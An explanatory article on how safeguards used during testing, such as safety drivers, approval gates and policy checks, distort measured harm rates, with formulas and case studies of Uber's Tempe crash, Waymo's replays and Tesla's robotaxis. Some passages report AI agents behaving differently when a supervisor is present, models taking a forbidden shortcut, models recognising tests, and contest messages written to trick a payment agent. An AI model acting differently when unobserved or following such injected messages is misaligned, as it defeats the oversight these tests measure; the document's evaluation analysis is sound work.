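# When safeguards present during testing disappear at deployment

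## How a safeguard changes what a test measures

Companies that develop self-driving cars usually test them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, who watches the traffic and takes over when something looks wrong. If the results are good enough, the company later removes the operator. In the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with an operator in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020. The record of the 6.1 million miles shows how the car and operator performed together. An operator who steers away from a possible collision makes the test safer, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) points out, but the outcome may then differ from the one the car would have had alone.

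Developers test both robots and language-model agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools) behind safeguards. A robot tries out new movements behind a filter that blocks dangerous ones. An agent runs code while a person approves each command, or inside a network with no internet access. Few people would want to run such tests without the protection, but it causes difficulty later, when someone removes it and has to estimate how often the system would cause harm by itself.

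A safeguard is any person, device, rule or software that prevents or limits harm from a system without being part of the system whose safety someone is claiming. The last condition matters, because the same object can fall on either side of it. If a developer claims that a language model is safe, a filter on the model's output is a safeguard; if the claim covers the whole product, filter included, the filter belongs to the system. Test scaffolding is the wider term for everything that testers add around a system: safeguards, but also measuring instruments, resets between trials and restrictions on where the system runs. (Researchers on language models often use "scaffold" for something else, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. A less confusing name for that software is a harness.)

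Unassisted risk is the rate at which the system would cause harm without the safeguard, and coverage is the share of those harms that the safeguard prevents. An intervention is any time a safeguard takes over from, stops or overrides the system, whether or not this was necessary. In a self-driving car, an intervention is called a disengagement, which means automated driving ends and a person takes control.

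### Three effects on the measurement

A safeguard's most obvious effect is to prevent harms that testers would otherwise have counted. When a safety driver takes over in time, there is no crash to report. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) acknowledges this gap in its analysis of reports to California's motor-vehicle department. Reported crashes can also be hard to attribute to the automated system or the driver, because in 18% of them the system had disengaged just before the impact.

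A safeguard can also change how the system being tested behaves. Jan Leike and colleagues called this problem the absent supervisor in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments. In one of them, an agent has to reach a goal and can save time by crossing a forbidden tile. It is punished for crossing only when a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. The designers wanted the agent to take the longer route in both cases. Their real-world example was the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

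Behaviour does not always change when a safeguard is removed, however. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models in the same miniature world, and all four preferred the hazardous shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. This offers limited reassurance because the prompts did not explain the rewards or the safety rule, so the models may not have known what the supervisor's presence meant.

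Safety drivers change too. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that better automation probably makes them worse at stepping in, because they lose track of the situation or come to trust the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagements may fall over the years because drivers have relaxed, even if the car has not changed.

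Safeguards also affect which situations arise during a test. Test environments leave out conditions that are too expensive, slow or risky to try, such as large outages and security breaches, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) adds that some conditions appear only in deployment. Safeguards cause some of these gaps. When an operator takes over a car at the first sign of trouble, nobody finds out how the car would have handled the next ten seconds. An agent on an isolated network can't damage a stranger's website. These harms appear in neither the count of outcomes nor the count of interventions, so they are the hardest to account for.

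### The basic model

Let h be the unassisted risk, c the coverage, f the rate of harm that the safeguard itself causes, and r the rate of harm that testers observe. Of the harms the system would have caused, a share 1 − c gets past the safeguard. Therefore

r = h(1 − c) + f

and, solving for the quantity of interest,

h = (r − f) / (1 − c).

Engineers who design shutdown valves and fire pumps have long used the first term. They multiply the rate at which dangerous situations occur by the probability that the protection fails when it is needed. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university notes on Marvin Rausand's textbook about safety-critical systems, gives the example of a fire pump in a building where a fire breaks out once every 20 years. The pump has a 2% chance of not starting and roughly a further 3% chance of failing during a three-hour fire, so it fails in about one fire in 20,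 or once every 400 years. An owner who knew only the 400-year figure might conclude that the building hardly needs a pump.

The term f is easy to forget. In October 2018, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, saw a car drifting towards his lane and took control "out of an abundance of caution", as Waymo (2018) put it in its collision report. He moved right and hit a passing motorcyclist, who was injured. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's own simulation showed that its software would have slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. If the simulation is right, the safeguard, in this case the test driver, caused the injury, and attributing it to the software overstates h. The error is large because the formula divides by 1 − c, so at 95% coverage each harm wrongly attributed to the system counts 20 times.

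Suppose a test fleet has one crash per million miles and the safety drivers cause no crashes (r = 1, f = 0). With this same crash record, the cars alone would crash 10 times per million miles if the drivers prevent 90% of the crashes the cars would otherwise have, 20 times if they prevent 95%, and 100 times if they prevent 99%.

The better the safeguard, the less testers can learn about the system from a count of outcomes. Small errors in c also matter more. If testers assume 99% coverage when the truth is 98%, their estimate of h will be off by a factor of two, whereas a one-point error at 50% coverage would barely change it. With a perfect safeguard, the record contains only f, so testers can't use it to estimate h.

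Testers also need many more prompts to draw a conclusion from a clean record when a safeguard is in place. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test with no harmful results should shift a reader's beliefs. Shifting the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% takes 458 prompts with no harmful results. A safeguard with 95% coverage reduces those rates to 0.025% and 0.05%, and by Kaur's formula the same shift then takes about 9,200 prompts. More generally, Kaur argues that a measured harm rate depends on the test procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. A safeguard can also change the measured rate while the model stays the same.

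### What happens to the safeguard at deployment

Four different things can happen to a safeguard when testing ends, and each has its own arithmetic.

A developer may remove the safeguard on purpose, as Waymo did with its operators. If nothing else changes, the harm rate in use is then h.

A safeguard may stay in place but weaken, for example when one person has to watch several machines or starts approving requests out of habit. If coverage, the share of failures the safeguard stops from causing harm, slips from 99% to 98%, the number of harms doubles, and at 90% it is ten times the test figure. A safeguard can also weaken when nobody changes it. Zhao and colleagues observe that the chance that a safety driver or a backup system succeeds depends on which failures it has to deal with, and that this mix shifts whenever the developer updates the main software. Coverage measured with last year's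 version may therefore not hold for this year's.

The developer may replace one safeguard with another, for instance by swapping the driver in the car for a remote operator. Both c and f are then new, and the old test provides no estimate of either. Two safeguards with equal coverage may also stop different harms. A remote operator who matches the driver on average could still miss cases where a half-second delay matters.

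Finally, the safeguard may disappear by accident. For example, an agent might lose its instruction to ask before acting during compaction, when its software replaces a long working record with a shorter summary. The harm rate is then h again, as after a deliberate removal, but the people in charge act as though they were still protected and take no other precautions.

### Counting interventions instead

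The first formula is only as good as the value of c, which testers seldom know. A second route avoids it. The harms that a safeguard prevents must equal the number of interventions multiplied by the share of them that prevented a harm. With i for the rate of interventions and p for that share,

h = r − f + i·p.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* provides real figures for this calculation. The lowest rate that any manufacturer reported in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, and simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would otherwise have ended in a collision. With the invented crash rate still at one per million miles and f still at zero, h = 1 + 76 × 0.2 = 16.2 crashes per million miles. The drivers prevented 15.2 of these, so coverage is about 94%. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real car,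 partly because the one-in-five figure covers only manual disengagements and some of the 76 may have been automatic.

The hard part is estimating p. One way is counterfactual replay, in which engineers re-run the recorded event in simulation without the intervention. For software agents, testers can log how often an agent tries a forbidden action separately from how often such an action takes effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) calls these the attempt rate and the effect rate.

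The value of p varies enormously with the definition of an intervention. Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact. Their p is far below one in five because they counted every occasion on which automated driving ended, for any reason, while some of California's rules cover only certain disengagements that bear on safety. Multiplying the number of events by p can give the same result for a long list of mostly harmless events as for a short list of serious ones, but the estimate will be wrong if the count comes from one list and p from the other. For example, combining the 76 disengagements with a p of 0.1% lowers the estimate for the same imaginary fleet from 16.2 to less than 1.1.

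For similar reasons, the intervention rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues say that treating it as one is wrong and potentially dangerous. Drivers sometimes take over only because a ride is uncomfortable or because they doubt the car in unfamiliar traffic, and these needless interventions inflate i. Drivers also miss dangers that by luck cause no harm, and these appear in neither r nor i. A company can make its rate look better by telling its drivers to intervene less.

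### The assumption behind both formulas

Both routes assume that the system behaves the same way with and without the safeguard, and that it meets the same situations. Researchers can sometimes check the first assumption directly. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 messages that people had written in a public contest to trick a payment agent, sending them to 14 language models in a simulated bank. In one condition, every transfer a model requested reached the bank, while in the other, a fixed rule checked each request first. Uchibeke's company makes the check, so it had an interest in the result.

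The safeguard changed the outcome but hardly changed the models' behaviour. In 68,970 matched runs, under policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models requested a payment 25,362 times without the safeguard and 25,420 times with it, a difference of 0.084 percentage points. There were 105 forbidden transfers without the safeguard and none with it.

The same data can be used to roughly test the second formula. Under those policies, the check blocked 148 transfers to forbidden recipients in 69,297 runs, so the formula predicts an unassisted risk of at most 21 per 10,000 runs. The 76,842 runs without the check produced 140 forbidden transfers, or 18 per 10,000. The two rates are close, but this may be partly luck, because 67 of the 140 transfers came from a single contest session.

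This result probably does not extend very far to other safeguards. The models could not see the check unless it refused them, and it refused only 187 of 25,640 requests, so it had little opportunity to influence their behavior. A human supervisor whom the system can see, or who argues with it, is a much stronger influence than a silent rule. Uchibeke declines to call the two conditions equivalent, and in 1,220 of the matched pairs the model asked for a payment in only one condition. Under a stricter policy that allowed no payments, models often tried again after a refusal, and 4,960 runs produced 9,385 blocked requests. Counting each blocked request as a separate harm would have double-counted many harms.

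This problem differs from the more familiar one of distribution shift, where a system meets inputs in use that differ from those in the test. Testers can reduce distribution shift by choosing test inputs that resemble real ones, but that doesn't correct for a safeguard. Even if a car drove the same streets in the same weather and traffic during testing as in use, its crash record with a safety driver would still be too low by the factor 1 − c, because the driver acts directly on the outcomes.

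Medical statisticians face this difficulty when they predict a patient's risk without treatment. Ideally, they would study people who never had the treatment, but according to *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, the data often include people who did. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that treatment lowers the frequency of the outcome the model is supposed to predict. This can make treatment use a more serious problem than other differences in the mix of patients, though researchers generally regard it as just one of them. Statistical methods exist to correct for treatment use.

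In some cases, the absence of a supervisor is only a distribution shift. In *Parenting* (2019), a method for training agents on human feedback, the agent gets no signal about unwatched actions, so it has no chance to learn that they go unpunished. When the experimenters removed the supervisor from a small grid world, the agent's policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other four it ran into a wall. But that supervisor only taught the agent and didn't block any of its actions, so removing it couldn't bring back harms it had been preventing.

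Safeguards are only one reason tests mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in real use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict conduct in deployment, and no test anticipates every way a system can fail. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats this evaluation awareness as a problem, along with narrow coverage of possible uses and unrepresentative prompts. Even with a correct value of c, the formula gives h, the unassisted risk, only under the conditions of the test.

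## Cars tested with a safety driver: Uber in Tempe and Waymo in Phoenix

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash and where the operator was looking.

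### The last six seconds

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle. When the car's laser scanner detected her, the label changed to an unknown object, then back to a vehicle, and it switched between the two for about a second. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it changed to a bicycle. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that appeared to be standing still or moving along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not designed it to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross, and it could infer this only by tracking the person steadily.

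The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and in such cases the system delayed braking for one second. Uber worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the car would sound a warning and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator began to steer with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

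The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

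Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was supposed to handle pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

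Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet for the logging and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside the driver to notice lapses in attention.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

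### What Uber assumed about its operators

Together, Uber's choices left the safety driver as the only defence against any emergency the software couldn't handle, and Uber had no good measure of how reliable that driver was. The choices were easier to defend if the driver was always watching the road. A one-second pause in braking matters less when someone already has a foot over the pedal, and a second braking system may seem unnecessary.

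Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in the Tempe crash was not among them. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

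Suppose a company assumes its operators will catch 99% of the emergencies the software can't handle. If an operator looks away 34% of the time and emergencies come at random moments, she may miss up to 34% of them instead of 1%, so up to 34 times as many could end in harm. The true figure would be lower, because a short glance often leaves time to react. The 34% also comes from one operator on one trip.

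The NTSB treats watching television at work, though it is misconduct, as a typical result of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less closely when it seldom fails. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are also worse at noticing failures when the failures are rare. A company that wants to know its coverage has to include both operators who are bored and operators who break the rules, because the difference doesn't matter to the pedestrian.

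As the software improves and failures become rarer, operators get less practice at taking over and have less reason to expect trouble. They may therefore catch a smaller share of failures during the same months in which the company collects the good results it needs to justify removing the operators. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. (In one of the others, the operator swerved away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one, so a safeguard can also cause damage.) Little in that record suggested that the software might fail to recognise a person walking across the road.

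When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. It also simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence about the software in general, because Uber's engineers knew which case it had to pass.

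Volvo's and Uber's simulations both applied counterfactual replay to a single crash. Waymo applied it to every takeover in a year of testing, including the many that nobody would otherwise have looked at again.

### How Waymo replays a takeover

Waymo's cars drove their 6.1 million supervised miles in 2019 in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. They drove by day and night but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo worked out, whenever an operator took over, whether the car would otherwise have hit anything.

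Waymo started each replay at the moment of the takeover. It gave its driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration at that point, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated how the car would have moved over the next few seconds. It used the software version that was in the car at the time. A later version would have done better, partly because Waymo had used these same events to improve it.

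Waymo then compares the simulated path with the recorded paths of all other road users. If the car never overlaps with any of them, the event counts as harmless.

An overlap does not prove that a collision would have happened, because the other road users were reacting to what the operator did. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up, so the driver behind has no need to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives into it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

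So when there is an overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with one generated by a model of how people avoid collisions. In this model, a person expects traffic to continue in a certain way, notices that it hasn't and, after a delay, brakes or swerves as well as a human could. Waymo calibrated its models on real crashes and near-crashes, with separate ones for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy trucks. Each model gives a single response to a given situation, although real people's reaction times vary.

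Some cases also need human judgement about how another driver would have reacted. One night, a car driving in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo car. In the replay, the Waymo car stopped completely, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed the other driver would not have tried to avoid the collision, because their driving suggested they were impaired or very tired. If Waymo had modelled an alert driver, the simulated crash might not have happened.

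If the vehicles still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the object involved, the speed and the angle. It uses the classes of ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, which run from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). An event is in class S1 if there is at least a 10% chance of some injury, and Waymo splits S1 by whether an airbag would inflate in any of the vehicles. It considers only the first impact, so it would miss the additional harm if a car bounced into a second, worse collision. But in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in the area, no later impact is worse than the first.

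The advantage of this method is that nobody has to guess how attentive the operators were. Schwall and colleagues expect Waymo's operators to be better than ordinary drivers at avoiding collisions, since they do not have to steer and can give their full attention to the road, but the NTSB says humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. The replay works in either case, because a collision the operator prevents by taking over appears in the simulation, and Waymo counts one that happens while the operator is looking at a phone as a real collision.

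### Three contacts per million miles, or 7.7

Waymo's cars were involved in 20 real contacts with other vehicles or people, including very minor ones, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. When Waymo simulated what would have happened without the operators' takeovers, it found another 27 contacts, for a total of 47. In two of the 20 real contacts, the operator had taken over before the impact, and the simulation showed that the impact would have been worse without the takeover. Waymo counted these two as simulated, so it reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

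The 18 actual contacts work out to about 3 per million miles, and all 47 contacts to about 7.7, or 2.6 times as many. Someone with only the crash log would have counted all 20 real contacts, or 3.3 per million miles, and underestimated the total by a factor of about 2.4.

These figures also give a direct estimate of coverage. One of the real contacts happened in a car without an operator. Operators prevented 27 of the other 46 events, or 59%. With so few events, the true share could be between about 44% and 72%.

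This is far below the 90% or more one might expect from a trained driver, and splitting the contacts by type shows why.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (mostly crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| All | 18 | 29 |

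In nearly all the rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, often while it was waiting at a junction, and an operator can do little to prevent that. When another vehicle pulls out in front of the car, an operator can brake early or steer away, and 14 of the 15 angled contacts occurred only in simulation. The overall 59% therefore averages very different values for different types of contact, and it would change in a city with a different mix of traffic.

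Waymo would also have misjudged what to fix if it had relied only on its log of real crashes, where the main problem appears to be getting hit from behind. In four of the simulated contacts, the car had slowed down to turn right with its signal on, and another driver tried to pass on the right. Each time, the operator took over, so these events aren't in the crash log. In the replay, the Waymo car made its turn and there was a collision.

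The ratio of 2.6 covers all 47 contacts, and Waymo expected no injuries in 30 of them. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Three of those were real and five simulated, so their ratio is about the same, at 8 to 3. Waymo found no events, real or simulated, in the two highest severity classes.

That last result offers only limited reassurance. According to current figures from Waymo, human drivers in Phoenix have about 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles on comparable roads. At that rate, an average driver would have had 0.6 such crashes in 6.1 million miles, so zero is unsurprising. Even a car with five times the human rate would have had about a 5% chance of having none. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too little to meaningfully estimate how often severe crashes happen.

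They also point out that other road users made mistakes in nearly all of the 47 events and in all eight of the most serious. Those mistakes matter for assigning blame and deciding what to improve, but they don't change the count, because a car without an operator will still encounter drivers who run red lights.

### Objections to the replay

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator could be wrong. Some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and some events that looked harmless might have ended in a collision without the takeover, for example if the other driver had been distracted.

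Undercounting collisions could distort the total more than overcounting them. If Waymo counted too many, a correction could remove at most 29. But more than 99.9% of takeovers ended without contact in the replay, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers. If Waymo wrongly classed one in a thousand of these as harmless, there would be about 29 more contacts, and the total would rise from 7.7 to about 12.5 per million miles. The method also favors undercounting, because Waymo applies its model of human reactions only after it has found an overlap, so the model can turn an apparent collision into a near miss but never the reverse.

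In Waymo's favour, only a tiny fraction of takeovers were related to safety. When an operator takes over on an empty street, the simulator is unlikely to miss a collision, so the error rate across all 29,000 takeovers is probably well below the rate among close calls. Each replay also starts from a real situation and covers only a few seconds, which leaves less room for error than an invented scenario would. Schwall and colleagues suggest improving the method by running each replay with a range of human reactions and giving each event a probability. An event that ends in contact in 30% of the runs would then count as 0.3 of a contact, which would make the uncertainty visible.

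A more basic concern is that Waymo evaluated its own system. It wrote the driving software, the simulator and the models of human behaviour, and it had a commercial reason to want a low count. The models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot re-run the events. However, Waymo published a count more than twice as high as the one in its crash log, described every event and drew diagrams of the worst ones. It also didn't use its newest software, which would have been an easy way to lower the count. These choices make it less likely that Waymo deliberately understated the count, but they don't rule out an honest mistake in a model that nobody else has checked.

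Needless takeovers inflate a plain count of interventions, but they are less of a problem here because they end without contact in the replay and so add nothing to the total. They can still make the car look better than it is. If an operator takes over well before a difficult junction and drives through it by hand, the replay may end before the car reaches the junction, and any collision the software might have caused there goes uncounted. Schwall and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened, and a replay of a few seconds cannot show it.

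### Disengagement reports in California

For years, the most widely available figures on self-driving cars came without any replay. California required companies with testing permits to report each year how far their cars had driven and how often automated driving had ended in a disengagement. These reports had the problems with intervention rates described earlier, such as drivers who relax or who take over for comfort, and there was also confusion over what counted as a disengagement.

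The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the driver had to take over for safety. But when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later explained why it was dropping the reports, it described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies could also have read the rule in either way.

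Disengagement rates depend heavily on how a disengagement is defined. Waymo's paper counts every time automated driving ended, and its figures imply at least one disengagement per 210 miles in Phoenix, or roughly 4,750 per million miles. In California, Waymo reported only 76 per million miles for the same year. The Phoenix rate is about 60 times as high, but this is not good evidence that the cars there were 60 times as dangerous.

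The DMV abolished the reports in new rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026. They had not provided "meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now have to report other things, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists:

- system failures that made a test driver take over
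- hard braking by test cars in automated mode, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph
- driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to move them
- total miles driven.

The California DMV is phasing in some of the new rules over several months, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

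The new categories are clearer and should remove most of the routine events that swamped the old figures, but they may also remove some that matter. Suppose an alert operator in Tempe had seen the woman three seconds before the impact and braked. The old rule would have covered this takeover, since the driver had to act for safety, but it could go unreported under the new one. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. It was working as designed, but the design was bad at recognising people who crossed away from a crosswalk. Uber would have had to decide whether this counted as a "malfunction or degradation", and it might reasonably have said no. The event would not have counted as hard braking either, because the operator, not the software, would have applied the brakes.

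The California DMV now requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company can test ordinary cars without one. Crash counts over such a short distance can reveal only a very bad system. A car with the unassisted contact rate that Waymo estimated for 2019 would have about a two-in-three chance of driving 50,000 miles on its own without any contact, and an operator would raise that chance. The DMV also requires companies to submit a structured argument that their vehicles are safe.

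### The driverless record since 2020

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without operators to allow a comparison with the 2020 estimate. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, 92.1 million of them in Phoenix. Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the list of crashes and check the counts.

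Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle are the best basis for comparison, because the 2020 paper used nearly the same category. It counted eight such events, or about 1.3 per million miles, but only three of them (0.5 per million) actually happened, and the other five were simulated. The driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.30 such crashes per million miles, compared with 1.32 for human drivers on similar roads.

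The driverless cars have therefore done much better than the replay predicted, and somewhat better than the real crashes of 2019 suggested. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3 and 0.30, because with eight events the true rate in 2019 was probably between 0.6 and 2.6 per million miles, if the simulated events were correct.

The estimate could still have been right for the software of 2019. Waymo has had years to improve on that software, partly by studying those same takeovers, and its cars now drive in a larger area. The later record does show that, by the time Waymo was driving without operators on a large scale, their absence did not lead to a large number of serious crashes that they had been preventing and the replay had missed.

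Waymo's crash rate has fallen much more for some types of crash than for others. The company now sorts its crashes into eleven groups, as does *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Across all its cities, it has had 12 airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections, or about 0.04 per million miles. The 2020 paper had five angled crashes of this severity, or 0.8 per million, so the rate has fallen by a factor of nearly 20. The rate of rear-end crashes fell much less, from 0.33 to 0.13 per million.

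Four of the five angled crashes in 2020 were simulated, whereas both rear-end crashes were real. The largest improvement is therefore in the category that depended most on the simulator. Waymo's software may have become much better at intersections, where the replays had shown the most trouble. Or the simulator may have overestimated crashes there, for instance if real drivers would have braked or swerved sooner than they did in the simulation. Both explanations fit the data, and the numbers from 2020 are very small.

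The injury figures show little sign that the driverless cars have become safer in recent years, as they should have if steady improvement were the whole explanation. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. The rate for the whole record up to June 2026 is 0.67. But the early rate is based on only about three crashes, so the two may not really differ, and Waymo has since expanded into other cities. As Waymo (2025) notes, the federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, which makes it harder to compare counts over time. The comparison with human drivers has hardly changed, with 85% fewer injury crashes in the early record and 82% fewer in the latest one. Most of the improvement since 2019, if it was real, probably came before the end of 2023.

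The only fair test of the 2020 estimate would use driverless miles with the software of that time, but Waymo drove just 65,000 of them. At 7.7 contacts per million miles, the expected number was half a contact. There was one, in September 2020, when another car ran into the back of a Waymo car. Waymo chose the end of the period to include this collision, which makes the count useless as a rate. A company could test such an estimate better by publishing a replay estimate for its last months with operators in a new city, and then the crash rate for its first months without them, using the same software on the same streets.

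## Tesla's robotaxis after the safety monitors left

Tesla began a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat of each car and could call a remote operator when the car got stuck. The monitor also had access to some of the controls in case something went wrong, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). Waymo's operators in Phoenix sat behind the wheel with a full set of pedals, so Tesla's monitors were probably a weaker safeguard from the start.

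On 22 January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, the vice president in charge of its self-driving software, said Tesla was starting with a few such cars in the fleet and would increase their share over time. According to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*, videos then showed other Teslas, with monitors inside, closely following the supposedly unsupervised cars. On those rides, Tesla had moved the monitor to the following car, where they could see the road but couldn't grab the robotaxi's wheel.

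Most of the Austin fleet seems to have started running without safety monitors only in the summer. In August, the crowdsourced Robotaxi Tracker logged 170 rides there over two weeks, in 54 cars, and none had a monitor aboard. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* cautions that the tracker relies mainly on riders who log their own trips, and that its creator, Ethan McKanna, had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. McKanna had also just improved the tracker's data sources, which explains part of the sudden jump in the number of driverless cars recorded. But riders posting online described the same change.

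By September, Tesla was also running cars without monitors in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. It still used monitors in the San Francisco Bay Area because California's permit rules require them (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

### Crashes with and without a monitor

Companies have to report certain crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For most of a year, Tesla was the only company that withheld all its crash descriptions as confidential business information. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions it had filed up to then, for crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. A safety monitor was aboard in every crash.

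Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces Tesla's descriptions of the 17 crashes. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while the Tesla was stopped. In six, the Tesla hit something stationary: a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a parked tow truck and, twice, a kerb. A remote operator was driving in two more, and in the last one a dog ran into the car. The injuries were minor, though one monitor sought medical care after an SUV hit the car from behind.

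Like Waymo's operators, monitors can do little about rear-end collisions, but a monitor might have stopped the car before it drove into a chain. The six collisions with stationary objects therefore show that monitors missed some of the slow scrapes they were meant to prevent. Tesla has not published the monitors' takeovers, so nobody outside the company knows how many other scrapes they prevented. Without those records, outsiders cannot replay the takeovers in simulation, as Waymo did, or use the formula that counts interventions.

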